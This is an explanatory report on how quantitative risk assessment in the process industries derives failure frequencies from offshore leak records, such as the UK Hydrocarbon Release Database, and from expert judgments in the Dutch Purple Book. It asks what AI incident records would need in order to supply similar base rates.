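# Failure-frequency databases and whether AI incident records can supply base rates

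## What a failure frequency is and how risk assessment uses it

A failure frequency is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as ruptures per vessel per year or leaks per metre of pipe per year. Exposure is the total opportunity for the failure to happen. Engineers who assess the safety of chemical plants and offshore platforms usually look these numbers up rather than calculate them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, normally puts the sudden rupture of a pressure vessel at 2 in a million per vessel per year, and assessors in the UK and abroad apply that figure to vessels that were not included in the original estimate.

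Records of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is implicated in harm, exist in public collections, legally required reports and developers' own logs. Whether these records can be used to work out how often an AI system fails in a given way depends on what a failure frequency consists of. The process industries have half a century of experience with the elements of such a frequency.

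### The steps of a risk assessment

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) calculates risk by combining how often each accident scenario happens with how much harm it does. The process industries turned to such methods in the early 1970s. Until then they had largely learned from accidents. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992) recounts that new plants held so much material and ran so intensively that companies could no longer accept accidents as a way to learn. Regulators still rely on QRA. Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB) revised its *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (2026) three times between February and August 2026.

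A risk assessor starts by identifying hazardous material and listing how it could escape. NEA's *QRA Technical Guidance* (2024), the manual for hazardous sites in Singapore, requires this for every significant inventory. A loss of containment is an unintended release of a hazardous substance from the equipment that holds it. A vessel can burst or leak through a hole, and for most equipment NEA has assessors treat holes of 10, 25 and 75 millimetres as separate scenarios.

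Each scenario then receives a frequency. From there an event tree follows the release forward. The gas ignites at once, or later, or not at all; the shutdown valve closes or fails to close. Every branch carries a probability, and multiplying along the branches turns one release frequency into a frequency for each outcome, such as a jet fire or an explosion. Physical models estimate how far the heat, blast or toxic gas would reach and what share of the people within reach would die. At the end the assessor adds up the outcomes:

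risk = f₁C₁ + f₂C₂ + … + fₙCₙ

Here f is the frequency of an outcome per year and C is the harm it causes, for instance in expected deaths. NEA wants the sum calculated for each point on a map. C then becomes the chance that a person at that point is harmed, and the results form a set of risk contours around the site.

### Counts, rates and probabilities

The best-known record of leaks is the Hydrocarbon Release Database (HCRD), in which HSE has collected offshore leaks since 1992. Bain (2017), in *Updated Leak Frequency Modelling Based on the UK Hydrocarbon Release Database*, used it to find out how often flanges leak, a flange being a bolted joint between two lengths of pipe. Small flanges, up to three inches across, had 18 relevant leaks in ten years. That is a count. Platforms had 182,187 such flanges on average during those years, so the exposure was about 1.82 million flange-years.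 A small correction for reports that did not name the equipment raises the 18 leaks to 18.22, and then

rate = events ÷ exposure = 18.22 ÷ 1,821,870 = 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ per flange per year,

or one leak a year for every 100,000 flanges.

One type of component can have fewer leaks than another but a higher leak rate. Flanges wider than 11 inches had only 2 leaks in the same ten years, far fewer than the small flanges, but platforms had only about 16,700 of them. Bain went back over fifteen years to collect ten leaks and found a rate of 3.87 × 10⁻⁵ per flange per year, nearly four times that of the small flanges.

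A probability is a number between 0 and 1, and it needs a stated period or occasion. If leaks happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one leak in time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A site with 10,000 small flanges has a leak rate of 0.1 per year. Over thirty years, the expected number of leaks is three, and the probability of at least one is 95%. For a site with 200 small flanges, the expected number over the same period is 0.06, and the probability is 5.8%. The expected number and the probability are almost equal when events are rare, so people easily confuse them.

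Jones allows risk to be either a frequency or the probability that an event follows some prior event. A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) needs both. For road tankers, NEA has assessors multiply the accident rate by the probability that a crash causes a release, which it suggests is about 0.05. An automatic shutdown system rated SIL 2 fails between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. Many tests of AI systems also produce probabilities per occasion. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 2 prompts in 100, converting that probability into a yearly rate requires knowing how many such prompts users send in a year.

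### How an error in the frequency reaches the result

A hypothetical site has 200 small flanges and one pressure vessel. We can use Bain's offshore rate for the flanges, since assessors use offshore rates on land when they lack better data, and HSE's figure for the vessel. We assume that a flange leak kills 0.001 people on average, because nearly all such leaks disperse harmlessly, and that a vessel rupture kills five.

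| Item | Number | Failures per item per year | Failures per year on the site | Deaths per failure | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flange | 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pressure vessel | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole site | | | | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The flanges leak a thousand times as often as the vessel ruptures, but the vessel accounts for five-sixths of the risk. If the true rupture frequency is ten times the figure in the table, the site's total risk is 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per year, 8.5 times the first answer. The same error in the flange frequency would raise the total only to 3 × 10⁻⁵. If every frequency is ten times too low, so is the total, and nothing later in the calculation corrects the mistake, even if the fire and gas models are good. Bain calls leak frequencies "direct multipliers" of the calculated risk and points out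 that they therefore affect how much companies spend on safety equipment.

Errors of that size are quite possible. *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2012), which sets out HSE's figures, also lists earlier estimates from other sources. For vessels holding liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), those estimates of the frequency of catastrophic failure range from 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a more than 3,000-fold difference. Some of the spread reflects different kinds of vessel and different definitions of "catastrophic". Still, an assessor who used the highest value for the invented site would report a risk about forty times that in the table.

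Official values are closer together but still differ. *The major accident failure rates project* (Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues, 2012) compares the UK and Dutch figures for pressure vessels. HSE's normal value was 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The Dutch manual gave 5 × 10⁻⁷ for an instantaneous release of the contents and another 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a release over ten minutes, which add up to half the British value.

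### Counted, modelled and judged frequencies

Most assessors use generic failure frequencies, which assign one frequency to every item of a type, whatever the site, design or upkeep. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006), a review of the frequencies behind Dutch land-use planning, describes this as the usual approach. The assessor counts the parts of each type on the site and multiplies each count by the generic frequency for that type, as in the table above.

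Three sources come up again and again:

- IOGP's *Risk assessment data directory* (2019), whose Report 434-01 gives release frequencies for process equipment on platforms and on land. IOGP, formerly OGP, is the oil and gas producers' international association.
- The "Purple Book", properly the Committee for the Prevention of Disasters' *CPR 18E* (1999), the Dutch guidelines for QRA, many of whose frequencies go back to expert judgments.
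- HSE's failure-rate data, which HSE compiled for decisions about building near hazardous sites. Singapore sends its assessors to these first and allows the Dutch values for road tankers inside a site.

Every number in such tables is a rate of failures per item per year, and a user cannot tell from the number how it was derived. The derivation notes in *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* show that HSE derived its own numbers in at least three ways.

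HSE's failure frequency for large tanks at atmospheric pressure is based on a count of historical failures. Among tanks that store flammable liquids, the rate of catastrophic failure was 5 × 10⁻⁶ per tank per year.

For small and medium tanks, HSE uses a modelled frequency that two analysts derived from a fault tree. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their frequencies, which is a close approximation when the causes are rare. If several things must go wrong together, the analyst multiplies the frequency of one by the probabilities of the others. Suppose operators fill a tank 50 times a year and misjudge the space left in it once in 1,000 fillings. That gives 0.05 overfills a year if nothing intervenes. Suppose also that an alarm fails to stop the filling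 one time in 10, an independent shutdown system fails one time in 100, and the air is still enough for a large vapour cloud to form one time in 10, the value NEA accepts for Singapore. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous clouds per year, which doesn't require anyone to have observed one.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single faulty gauge can disable both the alarm and the shutdown, so that the alarm fails whenever the shutdown does, the answer is ten times higher. For this reason, NEA forbids assessors from counting barriers that share a common cause of failure. It also accepts fault trees for loss of containment only where no suitable historical rate exists and the scenario is very specific. Each input to a fault tree must also come from records or be guessed.

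The third kind is a judged frequency. HSE based its figure for single-walled refrigerated tanks, 4 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophic failures per year, on a literature review. For double-walled tanks, experts lowered this figure eightyfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁷, based on their judgment of how often the outer wall would hold when the inner one failed.

Many published values mix the three. A 1983 survey of LPG vessels in the UK found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years, and an update to 1992, which assumed that none had happened since, lowered the estimate to 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. HSE nevertheless kept 2 × 10⁻⁶ because about 95% of the vessels in the survey held less than a tonne, and larger ones might behave differently. Its value therefore depends on both a count of zero failures and a judgment about which vessels the count represents. Bellamy and colleagues concluded that few of the recommended values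 for onshore plants appeared to come from incident data and equipment populations that represent those plants.

### What a record needs before it can yield a base rate

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in a stated population, before considering the details of a particular case. A record can supply a base rate if it has a fixed definition of the event, its users know how complete it is, someone has counted the exposure, it contains enough events, and the population it covers resembles the case at hand. Bellamy and colleagues had difficulty with all five conditions when they examined whether recent accidents in the UK and the Netherlands could supply new failure rates for pressure vessels and pipes.

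The analysts wanted to count only failures of the material of a vessel or pipe, not, for instance, leaks at a flange. None of the existing classifications was clear enough to pick these out, so in many cases the analysts had to go back to the written account of the accident to see what had broken. They also suspected that some of the vessels recorded as pressure vessels were not pressure vessels. Every such decision changes the count, so nobody can compare rates from two records that use different definitions.

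An incomplete record understates the true failure rate. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by what statisticians call the reporting probability, the chance that an event enters the record. If a record is known to include a quarter of all events, people can multiply its rate by four to estimate the true rate. If the fraction is unknown, the record gives only a lower limit. Earlier reviewers of pressure vessel failures had warned that the literature probably omitted minor failures, which are the most numerous.

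Although the industry had good descriptions of its accidents, the same reviewers did not try to calculate a failure rate, because they had no reliable figure for the number of pressure vessels in the UK or worldwide. Bellamy and colleagues tried to count the equipment at 32 sites. The safety reports that companies file with regulators were a fair source for vessels in the UK and a poor one in the Netherlands. They were nearly useless for pipework in both countries, though one Dutch company that stored LPG had stated its total length of pipe accurately. The Dutch team counted spherical storage vessels on Google Earth, which worked rather well, but satellite images do not show what is indoors or what a pipe contains.

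None of the 63 Dutch accidents in the study involved the failure of a pressure vessel, nor did any of the 23 British accidents serious enough for the European Union's register. This is to be expected, because at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ ruptures per vessel per year, a country with 10,000 pressure vessels would have one rupture every fifty years on average. A record with few or no events still has some value, but it is consistent with a wide range of rates.

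Practitioners disagree about the last condition, that the population should resemble the case at hand. HSE first derived many of its generic rates in the early 1980s, for chlorine plants, and offers them elsewhere as a starting point. Iddir, a risk engineer at Technip France, argues that an average taken from many industries may be too high or too low for a particular plant, and that assessors must be able to adjust it up or down according to the causes of leaks and the precautions they find there. NEA is wary of such adjustments and rejects any for good management unless the assessor has a strong justification, because some of the equipment in the historical record already benefited from it, so a further discount would count it twice. NEA adds that a well-run plant may change hands.

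NEA's objection is sound where a precaution was already common among the recorded equipment, but weaker where the precaution is new, and NEA itself allows for credit in that case. Precautions for AI may usually be new relative to the record, because developers replace their systems within months and the record always describes earlier ones. The following sections test the five conditions in turn, starting with the offshore leak record, the most comprehensive in the process industries.

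## How offshore leak records become failure frequencies

The HCRD exists because of an accident on Piper Alpha, a platform off Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak there started a fire that killed 167 men, as Berthereau recounts in *Piper Alpha disaster* (2013). Maintenance workers had left a job incomplete, and light liquid hydrocarbons escaped through a loose flange, according to *Major incident descriptions* (2017) by DNV, the risk consultancy where Bain works.

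Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, found that nobody knew how often offshore leaks happened. Most accident records of the time included an event only if it had stopped work for more than 24 hours. Bruce (1995), the HSE engineer responsible for the database that followed, points out in *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database* that the first explosion on Piper Alpha involved perhaps 60 kilograms of gas. If the fire had not spread, the rules might not have required a report. Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database of leaks, spills and ignitions, and named QRA as a main use of the data. An earlier paper by Bruce quotes the recommendation in full.

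In April 1992, HSE lowered the reporting threshold, requiring operators to report any hydrocarbon release that shut down plant, set off a gas detector or led someone to take action against a possible fire. Operators reported 44 releases in 1991, 167 in 1992, 228 in 1993 and 315 in 1994. Bruce attributes the first jump to the new definition and the later rise mostly to operators learning what they had to report. New laws requiring companies to report AI incidents will probably produce a similar rise in reports for the same reasons.

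Even the new system missed events. By March 1995 the database held 20 releases that had caught fire. HSE then found that operators had filed another 47 hydrocarbon fires under a category meant for other kinds of fire, and that 39 of them belonged in the database. Adding those 39 raised the recorded share of releases that ignited from about 3% to about 9%.

### What HSE collects

Operators have always been legally required to notify HSE of a release, but the details that analysts need to calculate a frequency came on a separate, voluntary form. OEUK, the UK offshore industry's trade association, still describes that form as voluntary in its *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics*.

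Each record in the version Bain used has 118 fields, including the date, the type of installation, the system and piece of equipment that leaked, the diameter of the hole, the pressure, the quantity released, the cause, and whether the release ignited. HSE removes platform names and the operator's written description before publishing the data.

Most entries describe small events. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases for the first three months of the year, though HSE has not yet validated the figures. Twelve were minor, including one of 0.783 kilograms of gas on the Magnus platform. The only major release was 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper B.

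In August 1994 HSE also sent every operator a questionnaire asking how many flanges, valves, pumps and other pieces of equipment each installation had. The answers took a year to arrive, six months longer than planned, because the work needed engineers who were already scarce. But every operator took part, so HSE could calculate leak rates for 120 categories of equipment using an actual count as the denominator, which few other accident records have.

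### From 4,656 incidents to 1,968

Bain's 2017 analysis began with the 4,656 incidents in the HCRD up to the end of 2015 and removed those that failed any of eight tests.

| Test | Incidents that failed | Why Bain removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 391 | The equipment counts cover only fixed production platforms |
| System | 1,226 | Operators did not normally count equipment in flares, vents and utilities; Bain also left out drilling and well work |
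| Equipment type | 88 | Nobody counted drain openings and drain plugs |
| Hole size | 827 | The hole was smaller than 1 mm |
| Pressure | 272 | The system was at almost atmospheric pressure |
| Deliberate release | 4 | Gas that the crew had released on purpose caught fire |
| Reportability | 1,270 | The incident would not meet the reporting criteria of 2015 |
| Date | 1 | The incident happened before the equipment counts begin |

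Many incidents failed more than one test, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the 2,688 that Bain removed. The remaining 1,968 are 42% of the record.

The tests for installation, system and equipment type keep only leaks from equipment that is included in the equipment counts. Operators must report leaks from mobile drilling rigs, but HSE has no usable count of the rigs' equipment because nobody knows how long each rig spent in UK waters. If Bain had kept those leaks, the calculation would have divided leaks from rigs and platforms by the equipment on platforms alone. As a result of these tests, the count omits some real leaks. An assessor who applies the resulting rate to a flange in a flare system assumes that it leaks as often as a flange in a production system, and cannot confirm this from the data.

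The pressure test removes leaks that would do little harm. Workers sometimes open a pipe they believe is free of gas, and a little gas escapes through a very large opening. Analysts doing a QRA assume that gas leaves a hole at full working pressure, so counting these events would add large releases that never happened. Bain set the limit at 0.01 bar above atmospheric pressure. For the 35 incidents with no recorded pressure, Bain assumed normal operating pressure, which probably keeps some harmless leaks in the count.

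In the hole-size test, Bain removed all holes smaller than 1 mm to try to make the early and late years comparable. The HCRD contains no such holes before 2001–02, and Bain could not tell whether operators had left these leaks out or recorded them as 1 mm. If operators had rounded them up, the test does not make the years comparable, because the early pinholes stay in the count as 1 mm leaks while the later ones are removed. The leak rate then seems to fall faster than it really did.

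Even the difference between "less than 1 mm" and "1 mm or less" affects hundreds of leaks. Offshore Norge's *UKCS-data* (2018), a technical note for Norway's own leak model, selected 2,855 relevant process leaks from nearly the same British records. About half had holes of 1 mm or less. Only 827 incidents in the whole database had holes smaller than 1 mm, so at least 600 of the selected leaks must have been recorded as exactly 1 mm, a size that Bain's test keeps.

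The reportability test applies the 2015 criteria to every earlier year. Although it can remove old incidents that nobody would have to report today, it cannot restore incidents that nobody reported at the time. The choice of criteria also affects recent trends. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) gives 92 releases for 2024 and 67 for 2025, a fall of 27%. Without the releases that met only the European Union's criteria and not the older British ones (30 in 2024 and 11 in 2025), the counts are 62 and 56, a fall of 10%.

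Which incidents to keep also depends on the purpose of the study. *Trends in Offshore Process Equipment Leak Frequencies* (Bain, 2021) kept 2,555 of the 5,101 incidents up to 2019, including pinholes and low-pressure leaks, which there was no reason to discard in a study of trends. Using the count from one study for the other's purpose gives the wrong rate, although both counts are correct.

### The flange calculation

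Bain calculated a rate of 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per flange per year for small flanges, using 18.22 leaks from 2006 to 2015. Operators reported 18 of these, and the other 0.22 is a share of four incidents from the same years that passed all the tests but had no recorded equipment type. Small flanges account for 108 of the 1,960 selected incidents with a known equipment type, or 5.51%, so Bain assigned them 5.51% of the four. For flanges between 3 and 11 inches, the same method gives 15.22 leaks in 966,950 flange-years, or 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ per flange per year.

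HSE's equipment counts define a flange as one face of a bolted joint, and most joints have two. Bain therefore halved the counts to get a leak rate per joint. An assessor who multiplies this rate by the number of flange faces instead of joints will calculate twice the correct number of leaks.

The leak rate for flanges wider than 11 inches is hard to estimate, because only two of them leaked in the ten years. Bain's rule is to use the last ten years if they contain at least ten leaks, and otherwise to go back until there are ten. For large flanges this means going back 15.47 years, to July 2000. Bain also calculated the rate in other ways, and the results differ widely.

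| Basis for the large-flange rate | Large-flange leaks counted | Leaks per flange per year |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten years | 2 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten-year rate for all flanges, adjusted for size | 26, for the size adjustment | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Last ten leaks | 10 | 3.87 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole record since October 1992 | 26 | 7.07 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rate changes threefold depending on whether it is calculated over ten years or ten leaks, and the whole record gives a rate almost six times that of the last ten years. The flanges and the definition of a leak are the same in every row.

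The ten-leak figure averages two periods with very different leak rates, so it describes neither well. Eight leaks happened in the first five and a half years, about 1.5 a year, and two in the following ten years, or 0.2 a year. The rate for the later period is more up to date, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only two leaks.

Bain's suggested solution, in the second row, also uses data from the smaller flanges. Over the whole record, large flanges leaked 1.914 times as often as flanges in general. In the last ten years the rate for all flanges was 1.207 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying the two gives 2.31 × 10⁻⁵. This has the advantage of using all 35 recent flange leaks rather than two, but it assumes that large and small flanges improved at the same pace. They may not have, since large flanges leaked about as often as the average flange in the last ten years, though two leaks are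 too few to tell whether that is a real change or luck. The adjusted figure is probably the best of the four, but an assessor who sees only "2.31 × 10⁻⁵" in a table cannot tell how much it depends on the assumption of equal improvement.

### Equipment counts that stood still

All these rates depend on a reliable count of flanges, and for more than a decade the HCRD did not have one. In the early 2000s HSE replaced its survey with an online system and left operators to update their own equipment counts. Many operators did not know this was their job, and HSE did not notice. From 2003–04 onwards the recorded number of every type of equipment stayed exactly the same, even though companies built new platforms, modified old ones and dismantled a few. Users of the data eventually noticed that the counts had stopped changing.

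In 2016, HSE, the industry and DNV GL (now DNV) produced better estimates of equipment counts. From about 2004 onward, the corrected count of flanges between 3 and 11 inches was 33% higher than the earlier one. Because this count is the denominator of the leak rate, the correction lowered the rate by a quarter. For years, the undercount alone had made the flange leak rates that assessors used too high.

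The correction was largely an estimate. Offshore Norge explains that when a system had no equipment count, the analysts used the average for that type of system. When a whole platform had no count, they used the count from a similar platform, sometimes multiplied by a factor. Offshore Norge concludes that the leak rates remain uncertain because of the equipment data.

The same problem has since come back. HSE's *Offshore statistics* page has release data up to 2021 but equipment data only up to 2016. To calculate rates up to 2019, Bain had to assume that the amount of equipment had stayed constant, and warned that if it had shrunk, the calculation could hide a rise in leak rates. This time the error would make platforms look safer than they are. *Safety in numbers*, a 2020 article in Hydrocarbon Engineering by Bain and two colleagues, describes a plan for operators to review their equipment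 counts every five years.

The quality of the leak reports has declined as well. HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* page explains that a single form now covers both British and European reporting duties, so that companies don't have to fill in two. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, equipment type and hole size are optional on that form. Many operators leave them blank or enter something that fits none of the categories. The flange calculation spread four incidents with unknown equipment over the equipment types, which makes almost no difference. For the years after 2015, Bain had to do this with a substantial share of the incidents.

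Flanges are among the easiest things to count in risk assessment, because they are bolted in place on a known list of platforms and their owners have drawings of them. Even so, the regulator and the industry lost track of them for over ten years. How much people use each AI system can change from month to month, so a count of that use will need someone with a clear duty to maintain it.

### How a curve supplies frequencies for large holes

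A QRA needs a separate frequency for each size of hole. The HCRD records many small holes but hardly any large ones, so analysts fit a curve to all the holes and use it to estimate the frequency of large ones.

The 2010 edition of IOGP's Report 434-01 used the function

F(d) = C(1 + aDⁿ)dᵐ + F_rup, for d from 1 mm up to D.

- F(d) is the frequency, per item per year, of a hole with a diameter of d or more.
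- D is the diameter of the equipment. F is zero for any hole larger than D, since a pipe cannot have a hole wider than itself.
- C sets the general level of the curve.
- a and n describe how the level changes with the size of the equipment.
- m is a negative number that determines how quickly the frequency falls as holes get larger.
- F_rup is an additional rupture frequency, a constant that stops the curve from falling towards zero at the largest sizes.

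Bain found that one such equation rarely fits small, medium and large flanges at once, because a and n change the level of the curve but not its slope. The 2017 analysis drops the bracketed term and lets C, m and F_rup each vary with equipment size, which leaves F(d) = Cdᵐ + F_rup. The current IOGP report (version 3.0, September 2019) uses DNV GL's analysis of the HCRD as its main source and provides curves for 24 types of equipment.

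For an 18-inch flange, Bain's values are C = 2.17 × 10⁻⁵, m = −0.69 and F_rup = 8.97 × 10⁻⁷. Putting hole sizes of 30 mm and 100 mm into the equation gives

F(30) = 2.97 × 10⁻⁶ and F(100) = 1.80 × 10⁻⁶ per flange per year.

The first number covers all holes of 30 mm or more and the second all holes of 100 mm or more. The difference, 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, is the frequency of holes between 30 and 100 mm.

The HCRD covers roughly 370,000 flange-years for flanges wider than 11 inches. At the rate of 1.80 × 10⁻⁶ per flange-year, those flanges would have produced fewer than one hole of 100 mm or more. The curve can still supply a frequency for such holes because the many smaller holes determine most of its shape, and the equation extends that shape to sizes operators seldom or never reported. Half of the 1.80 × 10⁻⁶ comes from F_rup. Bain acknowledges that quite different combinations of C, m and F_rup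 can fit the data about equally well, especially for the largest flanges.

The curve's shape comes from all the holes since 1992, but its level comes mostly from the last ten years, so it is correct only if the mix of large and small holes has stayed the same. For equipment wider than 20 inches, which is rare in the North Sea, Bain uses the 20-inch values. This matters most for onshore gas plants, where assessors apply offshore rates to much larger pipes.

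The recorded hole sizes are doubtful. A leak normally flows fastest at the start, when the pressure is highest. Offshore Norge's note compares the initial flow of each leak, calculated from its recorded hole size and pressure, with the average flow over the whole leak. In about two-thirds of the cases the initial flow was no higher than the average, so some of the recorded values must be wrong. The Norwegian model therefore takes its parameters mainly from Norwegian leaks. The leak counts appear more reliable. From 2012 to 2016, the British rate for leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second was within about 25% of the Norwegian rate, even though the two countries collect their data separately.

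In Bain's figures for the 18-inch flange, holes above 100 mm are more frequent than holes between 30 and 100 mm. In *Improvement in Release Frequencies for Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Crerand, Chynoweth and Richardson of Shell had noted the same pattern in earlier curves for large pipes. They considered it unrealistic because thick steel should suffer a very large hole less often than a moderate one. In 2012 they persuaded HSE to let them read the operators' written descriptions of all 85 releases with a recorded hole above 100 mm.

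Many of the recorded holes were not equipment failures. In some cases, gas or liquid had left through the normal opening of a vent or flare, and the operator had entered the width of that opening as the hole size. For pipes wider than 11 inches, the database listed eight releases through holes above 100 mm. One released 1.5 kilograms of gas over ten minutes, at 0.13 bar above atmospheric pressure. Only one of the eight was the kind of accident that a QRA models. A 2-inch pipe had broken out of a 16-inch pipe, and 17 tonnes of gas escaped through the resulting 4-inch hole in twelve minutes. In nearly twenty years of records, no pipe, valve or flange wider than 100 mm had broken completely open at working pressure.

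This is strong evidence that numerical filters are not enough for the rarest and worst events. Bain's pressure limit of 0.01 bar would not by itself have removed the release at 0.13 bar. Someone had to read the descriptions, which was feasible for 85 records but would be much harder for 4,656. Crerand and colleagues' frequencies for the largest holes were in several cases about a tenth of those used earlier.

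A record without ruptures does not justify setting the rupture term to zero. At 8.97 × 10⁻⁷ per year, 370,000 flange-years would contain a third of a rupture on average, so one would expect to see none. The database also contained no holes of 50 to 100 mm in the largest pipes, but the Shell team thought a frequency of zero "a little optimistic" and entered 6 × 10⁻⁷ per metre per year.

The revised IOGP frequencies, the best-documented failure frequencies in the process industries, are about 60% lower overall than the ones they replaced, and Hydrocarbon Engineering notes that some safety measures may no longer seem justified as a result. The article gives four main reasons for the drop: operators reported fewer leaks, and the analysts chose a ten-year window, reassessed which incidents to include and corrected the equipment counts. Only the first reason is purely a matter of what operators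 reported, because the other three are decisions about how to use the record.

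## The expert judgments behind the Purple Book's failure frequencies

Offshore operators have reported enough flange leaks for analysts to estimate a leak frequency by dividing the number of leaks by the exposure, but pressure vessels on land rupture too rarely for this method. The Purple Book, the Dutch guidelines for quantitative risk assessment (QRA), still gives three failure frequencies for these vessels. The Dutch risk analyst Ben Ale presented these values and explained where they came from in a 2017 talk, *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions*.

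| Release from a pressure vessel | Frequency per vessel per year | One event expected in |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contents at once | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million vessel-years |
| The whole contents within ten minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million vessel-years |
| A leak through a 10 mm hole | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 vessel-years |

The last column is 1 divided by the frequency, so a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per vessel-year means an average of one such release every 2,000,000 vessel-years. The probability of at least one in that period is 63%. A country with 10,000 pressure vessels would have ten such releases every 2,000 years on average, and ten is the number of events Bain wanted before calculating a leak rate for flanges.

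The values are suspiciously round. The two large releases have exactly the same frequency, and the small hole is exactly twenty times as frequent, whereas the flange rates are figures such as 1.57 and 3.87 because Bain divided one number by another. The choice of releases is also a convention. The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) maintains the calculation method that grew out of these guidelines. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the method's scope and limits, explains that the same three releases represent all the many ways a storage tank can fail, partly to save computing time and partly because too few failure data existed for a finer division.

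### From vessel surveys to the Purple Book

Ale traces the vessel figures back through thirty years of documents. The oldest, which are the closest to observed failures, are a survey of pressure vessels by Phillips and Warwick (1969), another by Smith and Warwick (1974), and a review of failure data by Bush (1975). Smith and Warwick examined defects in vessels "built to high standards of construction" and what those defects implied for the cooling circuits of nuclear reactors. The vessels were therefore a favourable population, not necessarily much like a chlorine tank at a chemical works.

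The next document is a chlorine study by AKZO, a Dutch chemical company. According to Ale, what later authors took from it was "really an assertion by AKZO experts", who relied on an internal study that the company never revealed. Nobody outside the company can tell how many vessels the experts considered, whether any had ruptured, or how far the experts departed from the published surveys.

For the same reason, outsiders cannot check Ale's account against the original. Others have also doubted the Dutch figures. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* had already examined their credibility and validity by tracing their history, and Pasman (2011) returned to the subject in *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book*. When Bellamy and colleagues began their joint project for the British and Dutch authorities, they described the existing failure rates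 as out of date and of uncertain origin. Their description is consistent with Ale's account but does not confirm the part about AKZO.

The figures then appeared in the COVO study (1981), a pilot QRA of six hazardous installations in Rijnmond, the industrial area around the port of Rotterdam. From there they passed into guidance that the Dutch provinces issued in 1994, into a document numbered RE-95-1, and into the Purple Book in 1999. Ale's chart shows no new survey of vessels after 1975, so the later documents appear to have given the figures more authority but no new data on failures or vessel-years.

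Ale says that many papers in between gave different values, either because their authors made different assumptions or because they copied a number incorrectly. He does not say which papers contain the copying mistakes, so a reader who finds two conflicting values cannot tell whether the difference reflects a judgment or a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make, and Ale's own chart misdates a version of RE-95-1 to the year 1006.

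Other parts of the Dutch method also come from the COVO study, including the frequencies for loading and unloading. RIVM's *Verslag Praktijkgroep Instrumenten Omgevingsveiligheid* (2026) records that the institute called these frequencies outdated for that reason at a meeting with users in March 2026. RIVM had asked John Spouge, a consultant formerly at DNV, whether up-to-date frequencies could replace them, and then ran a pilot on road tankers that deliver LPG to filling stations. The pilot used American data, which gave a higher frequency than the Dutch one. RIVM decided not to raise the Dutch figure, reasoning that procedures and protection appear to be better in the Netherlands.

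RIVM gave its judgment about Dutch practice more weight than a newer count, and so kept a figure from the late 1970s in use. It may be right about Dutch filling stations, but it did not quantify the difference, and NEA refuses to give this kind of credit for good management without strong justification.

The rule that no release lasts longer than 1,800 seconds also comes from the 1994 provincial guidance. RIVM found no justification for it in that document. One possible explanation is that the fire brigade would have stepped in by then, but people RIVM interviewed said half an hour is often unrealistic. RIVM is now considering a limit of an hour, which would raise the calculated risk for some substances.

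### Sources that borrow from one another

A QRA needs frequencies for pumps, valves and instruments as well as vessels, and many of those came from experts too. Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Expert opinion*, single out two early sources, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor accidents (WASH-1400) and a 1977 collection of reliability data from an association of electrical engineers (IEEE Standard 500). Both relied on unstructured surveys, which collected numbers from experts without a formal procedure for questioning them or testing how good their answers were.

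A database of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the COVO study, and HSE's 1978 and 1981 reports on the hazards around Canvey Island in the Thames estuary later took most of their data from these two sources. The British and Dutch traditions of risk assessment therefore draw partly on the same sources. An assessor who finds similar failure rates for a pump in the Canvey reports and the COVO study might take one as confirmation of the other, but both may repeat the same experts' judgments. Repeated estimates of AI risk call for the same caution, because ten reports that quote one survey of experts provide no more evidence than the survey itself.

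Bedford and Cooke consider expert judgment useful where cost, technical difficulty or the uniqueness of a system makes it impossible to collect enough observations. They contrast the early surveys with the structured ones that the US regulator used in 1989. The older numbers are weak because nobody had tested the people who supplied them. Ale, who has served as such an expert, knows of only one evaluation of his expertise. He never learned the result, and thinks there is a significant probability that his score "was not good at all". He sees no reason to assume that the other experts would have done better.

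### The causes left out

The Purple Book states that its default frequencies for pressure vessels apply only where there is no corrosion, operating error, external impact or fatigue from vibration. The COVO study contained the same warning, and Ale remarks that people usually forget it.

Without the condition the number has a different meaning. If any one of several causes can rupture a vessel, the total frequency is approximately the sum of the frequencies for each cause:

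f(total) = f(default) + f(corrosion) + f(vibration) + f(operating error) + f(impact)

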